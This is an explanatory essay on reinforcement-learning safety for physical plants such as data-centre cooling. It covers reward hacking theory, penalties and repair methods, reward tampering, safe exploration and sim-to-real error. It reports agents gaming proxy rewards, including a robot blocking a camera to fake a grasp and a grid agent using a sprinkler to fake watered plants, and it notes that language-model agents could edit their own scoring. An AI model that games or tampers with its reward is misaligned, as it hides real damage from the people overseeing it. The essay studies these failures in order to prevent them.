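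The second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies, is more encouraging. For any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not score them all the same. Gradually turning the true reward's direction until two policies first tie produces such a proxy. It is unhackable because a tie merges two ranks without reversing them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. For example, a controller with nothing to observe might have three policies, which choose setting B never, half the time, and always. Their visit counts lie on a line, so any reward function ranks them in that order, ranks them in the opposite order, or makes all three tie. It can never make only two of them tie. The correction is minor because policies rarely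 line up like this in practice. The paper also proves a counterpart of the first theorem for errors in a model of the system, such as a simulator.

An operator who compares a handful of fixed policies has a finite set, so an imperfect reward may rank them without a mistake. But the proof starts from the true reward, so it doesn't help anyone who cannot write that reward down. Training also usually searches through policies whose probabilities vary continuously, and the first theorem applies to those.

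Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find them. The definition also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy with a low proxy score would do surprising good. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided hacking. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

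### Comparing with the controller already in place

Laidlaw and colleagues ask a more practical question: does the optimised policy do worse than what we had before? They start from a reference policy, such as the old controller or a model of human drivers. A proxy qualifies as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward, with some correlation $r > 0$, in the situations that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy $\pi$ that optimises this proxy ends up with a lower true return than the reference policy:

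$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R).$$

This definition excludes trivial reversals and explains why sensible designers choose proxies that fail. Under the old controller, the racks probably warmed and cooled together, so a sensor on one rack was enough to estimate the temperature of the others. The new agent finds settings that the old controller rarely used, and at those settings the sensor reading no longer tracks the temperature of the hottest rack. Pan and colleagues had already found that hacking occurred in most of their cases despite a positive correlation between proxy and true reward.

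The remedy is to penalise the agent for leaving familiar territory. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that a policy encounters over time. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ its standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new distribution departs from the old one. Suppose a new policy spends all its time in a situation where the old controller spent half its time. The divergence is then 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If the old controller spent only 1% of its time there, it is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. If the old controller was never there, the divergence is infinite.

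They also prove that the true improvement, measured in standard deviations, is at least $\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}\right)$, where $g$ is the improvement on the proxy. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 99, the bound is about −6.2, so the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any true improvement.

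Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the new policy's choice of action with the old policy's in each situation. On a physical system, this penalty can miss harmful changes. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step looked almost identical to it by this measure, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A cooling agent could overheat the hall in the same way by always choosing a slightly warmer setting than the old controller would have. The penalty on $\mu_\pi$ detects such drift because it also compares the states the policies reach.

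The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Simulated task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks, but adding the penalty produced better results than the reference policy in each. In the pandemic task the improvement was small compared with what was possible, because the penalty kept the policy too close to old behaviour to reach a much better one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and kept the one with the best true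 reward, which is hard to do in practice because a designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues assume that the designers don't know the true reward but know roughly how well it correlates with the proxy. They consider every reward function with that correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This again produces a chi-squared penalty, with a different strength and a correction for the proxy reward the policy earns.

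In the traffic simulator, the robust policy's worst-case score was −268, against about −19,600 for the older method of Laidlaw and colleagues, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. On the true reward, the robust policy scored −750, worse than the older method's −666, though both beat the reference policy's −1,004. In the pandemic simulator, the robust policy did better than the older method on both measures. Its true reward was −11.01, against −12.84 for the older method and −12.01 for the reference policy. The older method therefore did worse than the reference policy in this rerun, which Laidlaw and colleagues would class as reward hacking under their own definition.

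The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation, $r$. Liu and colleagues trained traffic policies with values of $r$ from 0.1 upwards. Of the eight values up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy that beat the reference. They chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, which designers can calculate without the true reward. This rule picked a good value here, but it might work less well for a different plant.

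They also tested a variant in which the designers know which quantities matter but not their weights, which corresponds to the first of Pan and colleagues' three errors. The extra knowledge raised the true reward to −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic task. However, the variant lost part of its worst-case advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from the designers' list.

### Repairing the reward with human judgements

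Another approach is to correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the correction in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record how this policy and a reference policy behave, and ask a judge which of two recordings is better.
3. Train a neural network to add a correction to the original proxy, so that the corrected reward agrees with the judge's choices.
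4. Return to the first step with the corrected reward.

The correction network is trained to leave the proxy's scores unchanged where the proxy already agreed with the judge. Where they disagreed, the network mostly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour instead of raising the score of the preferred one. This suits reward hacking, where the usual problem is that some bad behaviour scores too high.

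The method produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four simulators: traffic, pandemic, glucose and a small grid world. After only two corrections, it did much better than every rival method in all of them except traffic, where one rival matched it. Each result is an average over three training runs.

The judge in these experiments was a program that chose between recordings by calculating their true reward, with some random error. A human judge would have a much harder job. In the glucose task, they would have to compare two recordings, each covering twenty days in 5,760 five-minute steps, and decide which patient fared better.

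Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a new policy on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than they had during the repair, and the policy's true performance eventually deteriorated. They advise stopping after the number of training steps used in the repair. An agent that never stops learning can't do this, so it would need new judgements for as long as it runs.

### Interfering with the measurement

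In setting B, the sensor gave a correct reading for its own rack, but an agent can also earn a high reward by making the measurement false. Researchers call this reward tampering, which includes disturbing a sensor or altering the computer memory that stores the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and note that the boundary is imprecise. For example, if the cooling agent aims cold air at the sensor, the reading is accurate for that spot but doesn't show how warm the rest of the hall is.

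Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simple version of this in the small grid world mentioned above. A robot moves around a grid watering tomato plants, and the true reward depends on how many are watered. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered, so the proxy reward is high. A policy trained on the proxy alone reached a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy. Adding the penalty for visiting states that the reference policy rarely visits raised the true reward to 9.17, because it discouraged the robot from using the sprinkler.

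The designers of this grid put the sprinkler there on purpose, so the experiment shows only that an agent will use a false measurement that is easy to reach. It gives little evidence about whether an agent would discover how to corrupt a real sensor. Skalse and colleagues cite an unplanned case, in which a robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. From the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the object, so it earned the reward.

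Interference needs different remedies from the other errors. A second measurement helps if the agent cannot influence it. Raising the penalty to 500 points per degree has no effect if the sensor never reads above 27 °C, and human judges cannot help if they see only the false readings. The repair method succeeded in the tomato grid partly because its simulated judge knew which plants were really wet.

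How much an agent can interfere with the measurement of its reward depends on its tools. BCOOLER could change water temperatures and pumps but could not recalibrate a sensor. A language-model agent with a command line may be able to edit the files or programs that produce its score.

### Can designers simply patch the reward?

Many engineers would say these problems can be fixed. If the agent blocks the slip road, they would add a penalty for waiting cars and train it again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this trial and error as the usual practice, and they accept that it can eventually produce a usable reward, though slowly and only with expert knowledge. BCOOLER's team did much the same when it rewrote conflicting limits during the trial. Patching the reward this way is sensible for code suggestions or ride-hailing, where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm.

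It depends on two things, however. Someone has to notice the fault, and the damage has to be small enough to learn from.

A hacked reward is hard to notice because it looks like success. Under setting B, the energy meter shows a 15% saving and the temperature sensor shows a normal reading, but neither shows the overheated rack. If a technician walks through the hall with a thermometer once a month, the agent may have chosen its setting 8,640 times between visits. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or a pandemic, the true reward may be visible only occasionally or not at all.

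They also tested whether software could detect bad policies. Three simple detectors compared a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one; guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89% across five tasks, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. These were first attempts from 2022 and better detectors are surely possible, but a detector that works on one fault may miss another.

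The size of the damage matters just as much. If a rack runs at 31 °C for a month, the harm is tolerable and the designers can learn from the error. If the same kind of error burns out a compressor or deletes a customer's only copy of its data, fixing the agent afterwards protects only later customers.

A patch also takes time, because a frozen policy has to be retrained first, and the patch can fail. The patched reward is still a proxy, and by Skalse and colleagues' first theorem it is almost certainly still hackable. When the designers moved the sensor to the hottest rack and lowered the penalty, they fixed one fault but introduced another that somebody also had to notice.

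If nobody is watching, the agent keeps exploiting the fault, and it gets better at this if it is still learning. Keeping the policy close to the old controller limits the harm without an observer, but it also reduces the gains. Owners can also connect an alarm to sensors that play no part in the reward. A thermometer on every rack would expose the problem with setting B within minutes, but an owner who had thought of hot racks could have included rack temperatures in the reward from the start.

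## What does trial and error cost on a system that cannot be reset?

An agent finds out what an action earns only by taking it or by generalising from similar actions, however well designers write the reward. If the cooling agent has always set 23 °C, it has no data on whether 25 °C would save energy or overheat a rack. An agent that always picks the setting that looks best may keep a mediocre one permanently because it worked early on. RL algorithms therefore make the agent explore. A simulator can be restarted after a bad experiment, but on a live system the damage stays.

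### How many experiments do harm?

The cooling agent makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. Suppose it uses the simplest method, a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, and suppose that a fraction $h$ = 1% of random actions do harm. Over $N$ decisions, the expected number of harmful actions is

$$N\varepsilon h = 105{,}120 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 10.5.$$

That is about 1,051 experiments a year, of which ten or eleven do harm. Most owners would accept this if the harm is a rack that runs warm for five minutes. If it is a burnt-out compressor, the chance of getting through the year without one is a more useful number, and it is $0.99^{1051}$, or about 1 in 39,000.

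Suppose the agent only tries settings within half a degree of ones that have worked in similar weather and load, and that 1 in 10,000 of these experiments does harm. The expected number of harmful experiments falls to about 0.1 a year, and the chance of a year without harm rises to 90%. The chance of ten years without harm is only 35%. The values of $h$ are invented, and a real operator would struggle to estimate them. Harmful experiments would also cluster, because almost every warm setting is harmful on the hottest afternoon of the year.

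An agent that stays close to known settings may never find a much better setting far from its present one. Small steps can also add up to a large change, as when twelve half-degree steps raise the temperature by 6 °C within an hour. A setting should therefore count as known only if it is known to be safe, not just because the agent visited it recently. The approach can work on real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a 2019 review, describes a controller of fans and water valves that learned a model of a large commercial data centre through random exploration within safe limits.

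Other methods explore deliberately, by adding a bonus to the reward for actions the agent knows little about. The R-MAX algorithm, for example, adds the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent has not yet tried often enough. This is efficient in a simulator, but on a plant it steers the agent towards settings that operators have avoided, sometimes for good reason. If R-MAX needed five tries of each of 13 settings in 100 combinations of weather and load, it would try to run 6,500 experiments, including the hottest setting on the hottest day. BCOOLER also used a bonus for uncertainty, but only after it had discarded settings that its networks predicted to be unsafe.

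### Why averages mislead the owner of one plant

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, where someone wrecks the robot for good on an average of one trip in a hundred. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one earns 80, so the direct route looks better.

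But a robot that always takes the direct route has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 trips. On average it earns about 8,900 points before it is lost, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. The average score per trip is a good estimate for a large fleet on its first day, but a poor one for the owner of a single robot or cooling plant that has to keep running for a long time.

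An agent that adds up all its future rewards can avoid this mistake if it gives enough weight to later ones. With a discount factor below about 0.92 per trip, the direct route still scores higher. The agent also has to know about the 1% risk, which a robot that learns only from its own experience can't discover without being destroyed.

### The assumption that every mistake is reversible

Most theoretical guarantees for exploration assume that the system is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some suitable policy. This assumption rules out permanent loss. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems violate it because they would break before the agent had explored much, as when a helicopter crashes and cannot take off again by itself.

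Whether a data hall is ergodic depends on what counts as part of the system. A technician can replace a failed compressor and return the hall to its earlier state, but nobody can restore a customer's only copy of a database once it is lost. Even where recovery is possible, an exploration guarantee that relies on it doesn't account for the repair bill or the weeks without cooling unless the designers include them in the reward.

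Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a requirement that the agent keep a way back. Let $s_0$ be a home state, such as the plant running normally under its old controller, and let $S_T$ be the state the agent is in when somebody ends the experiment at an unpredictable time $T$. The agent doesn't know exactly how the system behaves, so it holds a belief $\beta$, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

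$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\Pr(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0)\big] \ge \delta.$$

With $\delta$ = 0.98, the agent must have at least a 98% chance of getting home whenever the experiment stops.

Defining safety as avoiding a list of forbidden states or actions is too simple, because safety can depend on how often the agent does something. Starting a compressor once is fine, but starting it ten times an hour wears it out. Requiring only that a way back exists is also not enough. Suppose a stopped chiller restarts only if the agent first opens the correct one of two valves, and opening the wrong one disables it. A way back exists, but an agent that doesn't know which valve is correct has only a 50% chance of taking it. The definition above handles this case because it requires one return policy that works across all the possibilities the agent considers.

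Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower bound on the chance of return by subtracting a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. Their algorithm finds the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the lower bound above $\delta$. It replans after every step. The resulting policy is safe under the agent's belief but sometimes too cautious.

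The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. The ordinary explorer, which followed an R-MAX-style bonus, soon got stuck in one and removed 3,214 units of uncertainty about the terrain. With the method set to a safety level of 0.98, the rover removed 7,680 units. It removed 12,660 at a level of 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70.

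So a safety requirement can improve exploration, because a stranded agent learns nothing more. Once the agent avoids the obvious traps, though, it again learns more by taking more risk. A safety level of 1.0, meaning certain return, was impossible on this terrain, and even 0.98 allows a 2% chance of never getting back, which few plant owners would accept. The guarantee also depends on the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't cover any hazard to which the agent assigns zero probability.

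A later algorithm, SafeMDP, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), starts with a set of points known to be safe and expands it cautiously. It tries an action only if nearby measurements imply that the action meets the safety limit and that the agent can return to the safe set. This suits a temperature that rises smoothly with the setting, but it suits computer commands poorly, because changing a single character can make a harmless command delete a disk.

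### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a more intelligent agent can't learn to behave perfectly in every world it might be in without taking such risks.

They consider agents that can face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change over time or never restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled so that its maximum is 1. $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

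$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

This demand seems modest because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent that has wrecked its plant still counts as optimal if no policy could now do better. The theorem also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It states that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, which rules out near-perfect rewards for ever.

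Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible, roughly, when the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause it with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent switches off the pumps for an hour on five occasions and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
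2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until the sixth time the pumps go off for an hour. From then on, every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best policy has a value close to 1, because it needs only one more attempt. The agent's own value stays below that, since No Heaven holds in the real world and the agent's experience is identical. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee.
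5. So the agent must try every such course of action infinitely often. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $p$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-p)^n$, which goes to zero.

A similar result covers agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never find out safely.

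The theorem matters less for a cooling plant than its title suggests, because it gives no estimate of when the disaster will happen. Consider an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It makes about 12 experiments in its first year and only two or three in the next nine. If 1% of experiments are fatal, a fatal one eventually happens with probability 1, but the expected number of fatal experiments doesn't reach one for about $10^{38}$ years. This agent can miss effects that show up only rarely, so it is not asymptotically optimal in Cohen and colleagues' sense, but no plant owner needs it to be.

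"Incapacitated" also describes some well-engineered systems. If the equipment physically prevents the cooling agent from choosing a destructive setting, destruction is inaccessible and the theorem is satisfied. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. They have in mind agents with broad powers, which would lose most of their usefulness if they lost access to every means of destruction. A language-model agent with administrator rights fits that description much better than a thermostat does.

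The theorem rules out any agent that is guaranteed both to find the best policy in an open-ended, dangerous environment and to survive the search. Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a different goal, and they propose an agent that leaves its experiments to a trusted mentor.

The paper also shows that an ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs every possibility by its probability, can sensibly stop exploring. In its example, a safe action always earns 0.5. A risky action earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the risky action once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops, even though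 it may be missing a better option.

### Why a penalty does not prevent the first disaster

A huge penalty for disasters does not help prevent the first one if the agent learns only from its rewards, because the agent discovers the penalty by incurring it. Suppose the designers subtract a million points for a burnt-out compressor. Until the first compressor burns out, the agent receives the same rewards as it would with a penalty of ten points or none, so it behaves the same way. The size of the penalty affects only how strongly the agent avoids the second disaster.

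Designers can get around this in two ways. They can give the agent prior knowledge, such as a model of the plant or records of past failures, or they can make the penalty rise gradually, as Zhan and colleagues did with temperature, so that the agent loses a little reward well before it reaches the limit. Gradual penalties work if there is some warning of the danger, but a compressor can fail without any change in the sensor readings. Even for temperature, other methods seem to do better. Ullah and colleagues' review of data-centre control cites a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on penalties in the reward.

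*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence on penalties because it counted every fall while simulated robots learned to walk. Two of its algorithms penalised each fall and tried to keep the average below 0.05 falls per episode. Both met this limit on the easiest robot, with 17 and 9 falls during training, compared with 3,899 for PPO, a standard RL algorithm with no such limit. Both exceeded it on two harder robots. In the worst case, a four-legged robot fell in about 96% of episodes at the end of training and 37,364 times in total, about twice as often as with PPO.

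### What a recovery controller saves

Daneshmand and colleagues' method, SafeExplorer, adds a recovery controller that can only stand and stabilise the robot. The learning policy acts while the robot is inside a safe region, which the designers define by the robot's height and tilt. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery controller takes over until the robot is back. The region starts small and grows during training.

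The table shows average results over ten training runs per robot. The fourth column adds the falls from training the recovery controller. The last column gives the learned policy's score with the recovery controller switched off, and PPO's score in brackets. For the first three robots, these scores come from separate training runs with somewhat different settings.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Including the recovery controller's training | Score without recovery controller (PPO) |
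|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 183 | 4,585 (3,525) |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 18,589 | 3,124 (299) |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 6,299 | 4,821 (3,555) |
| Walker2D | 37,954 | 9,634 | 10,661 | 260 (861) |

The large reductions in the third column depend on already having a good recovery controller. If the owner has to train one for a single use, the reduction for Ant shrinks from 43-fold to 2-fold. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest training the controller in a simulator or a controlled rig, where falls do little harm, and reusing it afterwards.

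Training with a recovery controller can also leave a policy dependent on it, as happened with the Walker2D robot. With the controller active, the policy scored 636, compared with 848 for PPO during training. Without the controller, it scored 260. Late in training, the controller was in charge 27% of the time. On the other three robots, the policy beat PPO even without the controller, but an owner can't assume that a policy trained with a recovery controller will work without one.

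An unreliable rescue controller can lead to more falls than having none. The Walker2D controller in the table rescued the robot from 97% of states in which a fall was imminent. When Daneshmand and colleagues substituted controllers that rescued it from 72% or 58% of such states, the robot fell about 120,000 and 116,000 times respectively, roughly three times as often as with PPO alone. They recommend measuring this rescue rate before training on the main task begins.

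These results come from simulated robots, and the numbers don't transfer directly to a plant. Ant trained for 8 million steps, or about 111 hours of robot time, so even its 866 falls mean one every eight minutes. At one decision every five minutes, the cooling agent would need 76 years to take 8 million steps, so nobody could train it from scratch on the live hall, whatever the accident rate.

The closest infrastructure example is a simulated district cooling system, which supplies chilled water to many buildings from one plant. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) compares two agents that had to keep the buildings comfortable while holding the plant's power below a cap. One was trained with a penalty for exceeding the cap, and the other with a safety layer that corrected its actions. Over 2,500 training episodes, the agent with the safety layer kept strictly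 to the cap, and its final reward was also better (−30 against −45). This agrees with the robot results, where intervening before an accident also worked better than penalising it afterwards. However, a power cap is easier to keep to than a temperature limit at the server inlets, because the plant's own settings largely determine its power, while the inlet temperature also depends on the weather and on what the servers are doing.

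### Can a deployed agent simply stop exploring?

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero before the agent starts controlling the plant would prevent the ten harmful experiments expected each year, because a frozen policy runs no deliberate experiments. This is the right choice for a system that hardly changes, such as the racing game that Gazi and colleagues describe.

An agent that does not explore can waste energy after the plant changes. Suppose the owner replaces a chiller, and running at 25 °C now uses 2 kWh less per interval than the agent's usual 23 °C. An agent that never tries 25 °C wastes about 210,000 kWh a year. An agent that keeps exploring at random can find the better setting, but it also runs 10.5 harmful experiments a year. If we ignore the energy that the experiments themselves waste, exploring is worthwhile only if the average harmful experiment causes losses equivalent to less than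 about 20,000 kWh. A briefly warm rack causes a far smaller loss than that, but a ruined compressor and the outage that follows could cause a far larger one.

The loss can also go unnoticed. If energy use rises above the forecast, the owner learns that something has changed, but the agent's data cannot show which setting would now be better, because the agent has stopped varying its settings. The old controller's records posed the same problem for BCOOLER's networks. In the chiller example, energy use at 23 °C might not change, in which case even the forecast would give no warning.

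Freezing the policy does not end all trial and error either. In the first heatwave hotter than anything in its training, any choice the frozen policy makes is an unplanned experiment. Ullah and colleagues note that researchers have seen data-centre controllers perform worse in the field as conditions shifted. Language-model agents also usually keep some deliberate randomness after training, because they normally pick each word by chance from a set of likely ones.

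A reasonable compromise is to explore in short periods, after a known change and with staff present. Two weeks at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 gives about 40 experiments, of which 0.4 are expected to be harmful at the earlier rate. Operators can choose mild weather for these periods and reverse a bad setting within minutes. This works for gradual changes only if someone notices them, and a filter that clogs over eight months leaves no record like the invoice for a new chiller.

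## Does training in a simulator or on past records remove the danger?

An owner who doesn't want an agent to experiment on a live plant usually trains it in a simulator or offline, on records of how the plant ran in the past. Mistakes during training then damage nothing. But where the simulator or the records misrepresent the plant, the agent learns something false, and the owner may discover this only once the agent controls the real plant.

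### How closely do simulators match?

A digital twin is a simulator that engineers build to match one installation and update with its data. For example, in *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) adapted a twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so that researchers can train agents without using the machine itself.

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) calibrated a digital twin of a working data centre on past measurements. Its average error was between 0.5% and 2.9%, depending on the quantity. Inside the twin, the best agent used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept the server inlets between 18 and 27 °C throughout. However, the agent ran the fans more slowly and chose colder water than the rules did. Zhang and colleagues note that records of rule-based control cover few of the possible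 settings. The twin's average error for the power of the whole cooling plant was 1.86%, nearly half the size of the saving, and it could be larger at the agent's unusual settings.

Policies trained in simulators can work in real buildings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a digital twin of an occupied house. They then ran it in the house for part of a heating season, without further training, and it kept the rooms within the comfort limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified model of a building. Over a two-month cooling season in the real building, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. A mistake in either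 building would have made a room uncomfortable.

The loss in performance can also be severe. For *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues built a rig on which an agent plays Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and sending keystrokes to a separate computer. When they moved an agent from the simulator to the rig, its score fell by 1,160% of the human level. (A fall of more than 100% is possible because agents can far outscore people in the simulator.) An agent trained on the rig itself reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps. Fast games are unusually sensitive to delays and blurred images, so the size of this loss doesn't apply to a plant with five-minute steps. But delays matter on some infrastructure too. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent that doesn't know how long a power grid's circuit breakers take to open and close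 can cause a short circuit by switching several in quick succession.

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) tested Pensieve, an RL policy trained in simulation, on a live website that streamed television to the public. The site randomly assigned each session to Pensieve or one of four other algorithms, which chose how strongly to compress each two-second chunk of video. If a chunk is too large for the connection, playback stalls. Pensieve had beaten simpler methods in its developers' tests. On the live site, it stalled about as often as a simple rule based on the amount of video already downloaded, and its picture quality was lower. Its picture quality was lower partly because its reward led it to maximise the data rate, while the simple rule aimed at picture quality.

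A better-controlled comparison used two copies of the researchers' own download-time predictor that differed only in their training data. The copy trained on an emulated network did far worse on the real site than every other method. The copy trained on data from the real site had the best picture quality and stalled less than all but one of the other methods.

### Why the agent finds the errors

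A simulator that is accurate on average can still mislead an agent that searches it for the best action. The agent picks the action with the highest simulated reward, which may be high because the action is good or because the simulator overestimates its reward.

Suppose a controller compares 100,000 combinations of settings, as many as BCOOLER generated at each step, and every combination would use 40 kWh. The model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 kWh. On average, the largest underestimate is about 1.5$\sigma$ among 10 predictions, 2.5$\sigma$ among 100 and 4.4$\sigma$ among 100,000. The controller picks the combination with the lowest predicted use, about 37.8 kWh, but the plant still uses 40 kWh. The predicted saving of 5.5% comes entirely from prediction error, and comparing more combinations would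 make it larger.

In practice, some settings are better than others. If their true energy use varies as much as the errors do, the chosen setting looks about 6.2$\sigma$ better than average but is really 3.1$\sigma$ better, so the search is still useful but delivers half the predicted improvement. Neighbouring settings also tend to share errors, so 100,000 similar combinations behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

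A bigger problem is that errors are larger where data are scarce. Suppose 99,000 of the combinations are familiar, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 kWh, and 1,000 are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kWh. The best-looking familiar combination appears to save about 0.44 kWh and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 1.6 kWh. The controller therefore almost always picks from the unfamiliar 1%, where it also has the least data on overheating.

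Developers often respond by training the agent on many versions of the simulator with different parameters, a method called domain randomisation. A policy that has to work in all of them can't rely on an error that appears in only one. But the method protects only against the variations that somebody thought to include. If every version leaves out the hot air that leaks back behind one rack, the agent can still exploit the omission.

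### Learning from records alone

Offline RL has the same problem in a form that feeds on itself. Many algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. They repeatedly adjust the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the recorded next state. The maximum covers every action $a'$, including ones that nobody ever took in that state. If the records contain only settings from 21 to 24 °C, the network's value for 27 °C is a guess. As *SMAC* (2026) explains, a guess that is too high becomes part of the target for the previous step, and training then steers the policy towards the overrated action. If the maximum adds an error of $b$ at every step, the errors build up to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 99$b$, so an error of 0.1 kWh per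 step grows to almost 10 kWh.

An agent that learns on the live system also overestimates the reward from some actions, but it corrects its estimates when it tries them. *A Tutorial* (2025) calls such overestimation benign for exploration. An agent trained offline gets no such correction until its policy controls the plant.

The usual remedy is pessimism. In the general form that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimate:

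$$Q_{\text{cautious}}(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a).$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the estimated reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The penalty $\Gamma$ is small for actions that appear often in the records and large for rare ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant called MOReL, which builds the penalty into a learned model of the plant by ending the run with a fixed negative reward whenever the model's prediction for an action is too uncertain. Other methods keep the policy close to recorded actions, as Zhan and colleagues did in their two server rooms.

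The penalty has to be large enough. In the example with 1,000 unfamiliar combinations, subtracting one standard deviation from each predicted saving, the weight BCOOLER used, would still leave an unfamiliar one on top. It takes about three standard deviations to reverse the choice. (BCOOLER needed less protection than this suggests, because most of its candidates were close to the current settings.)

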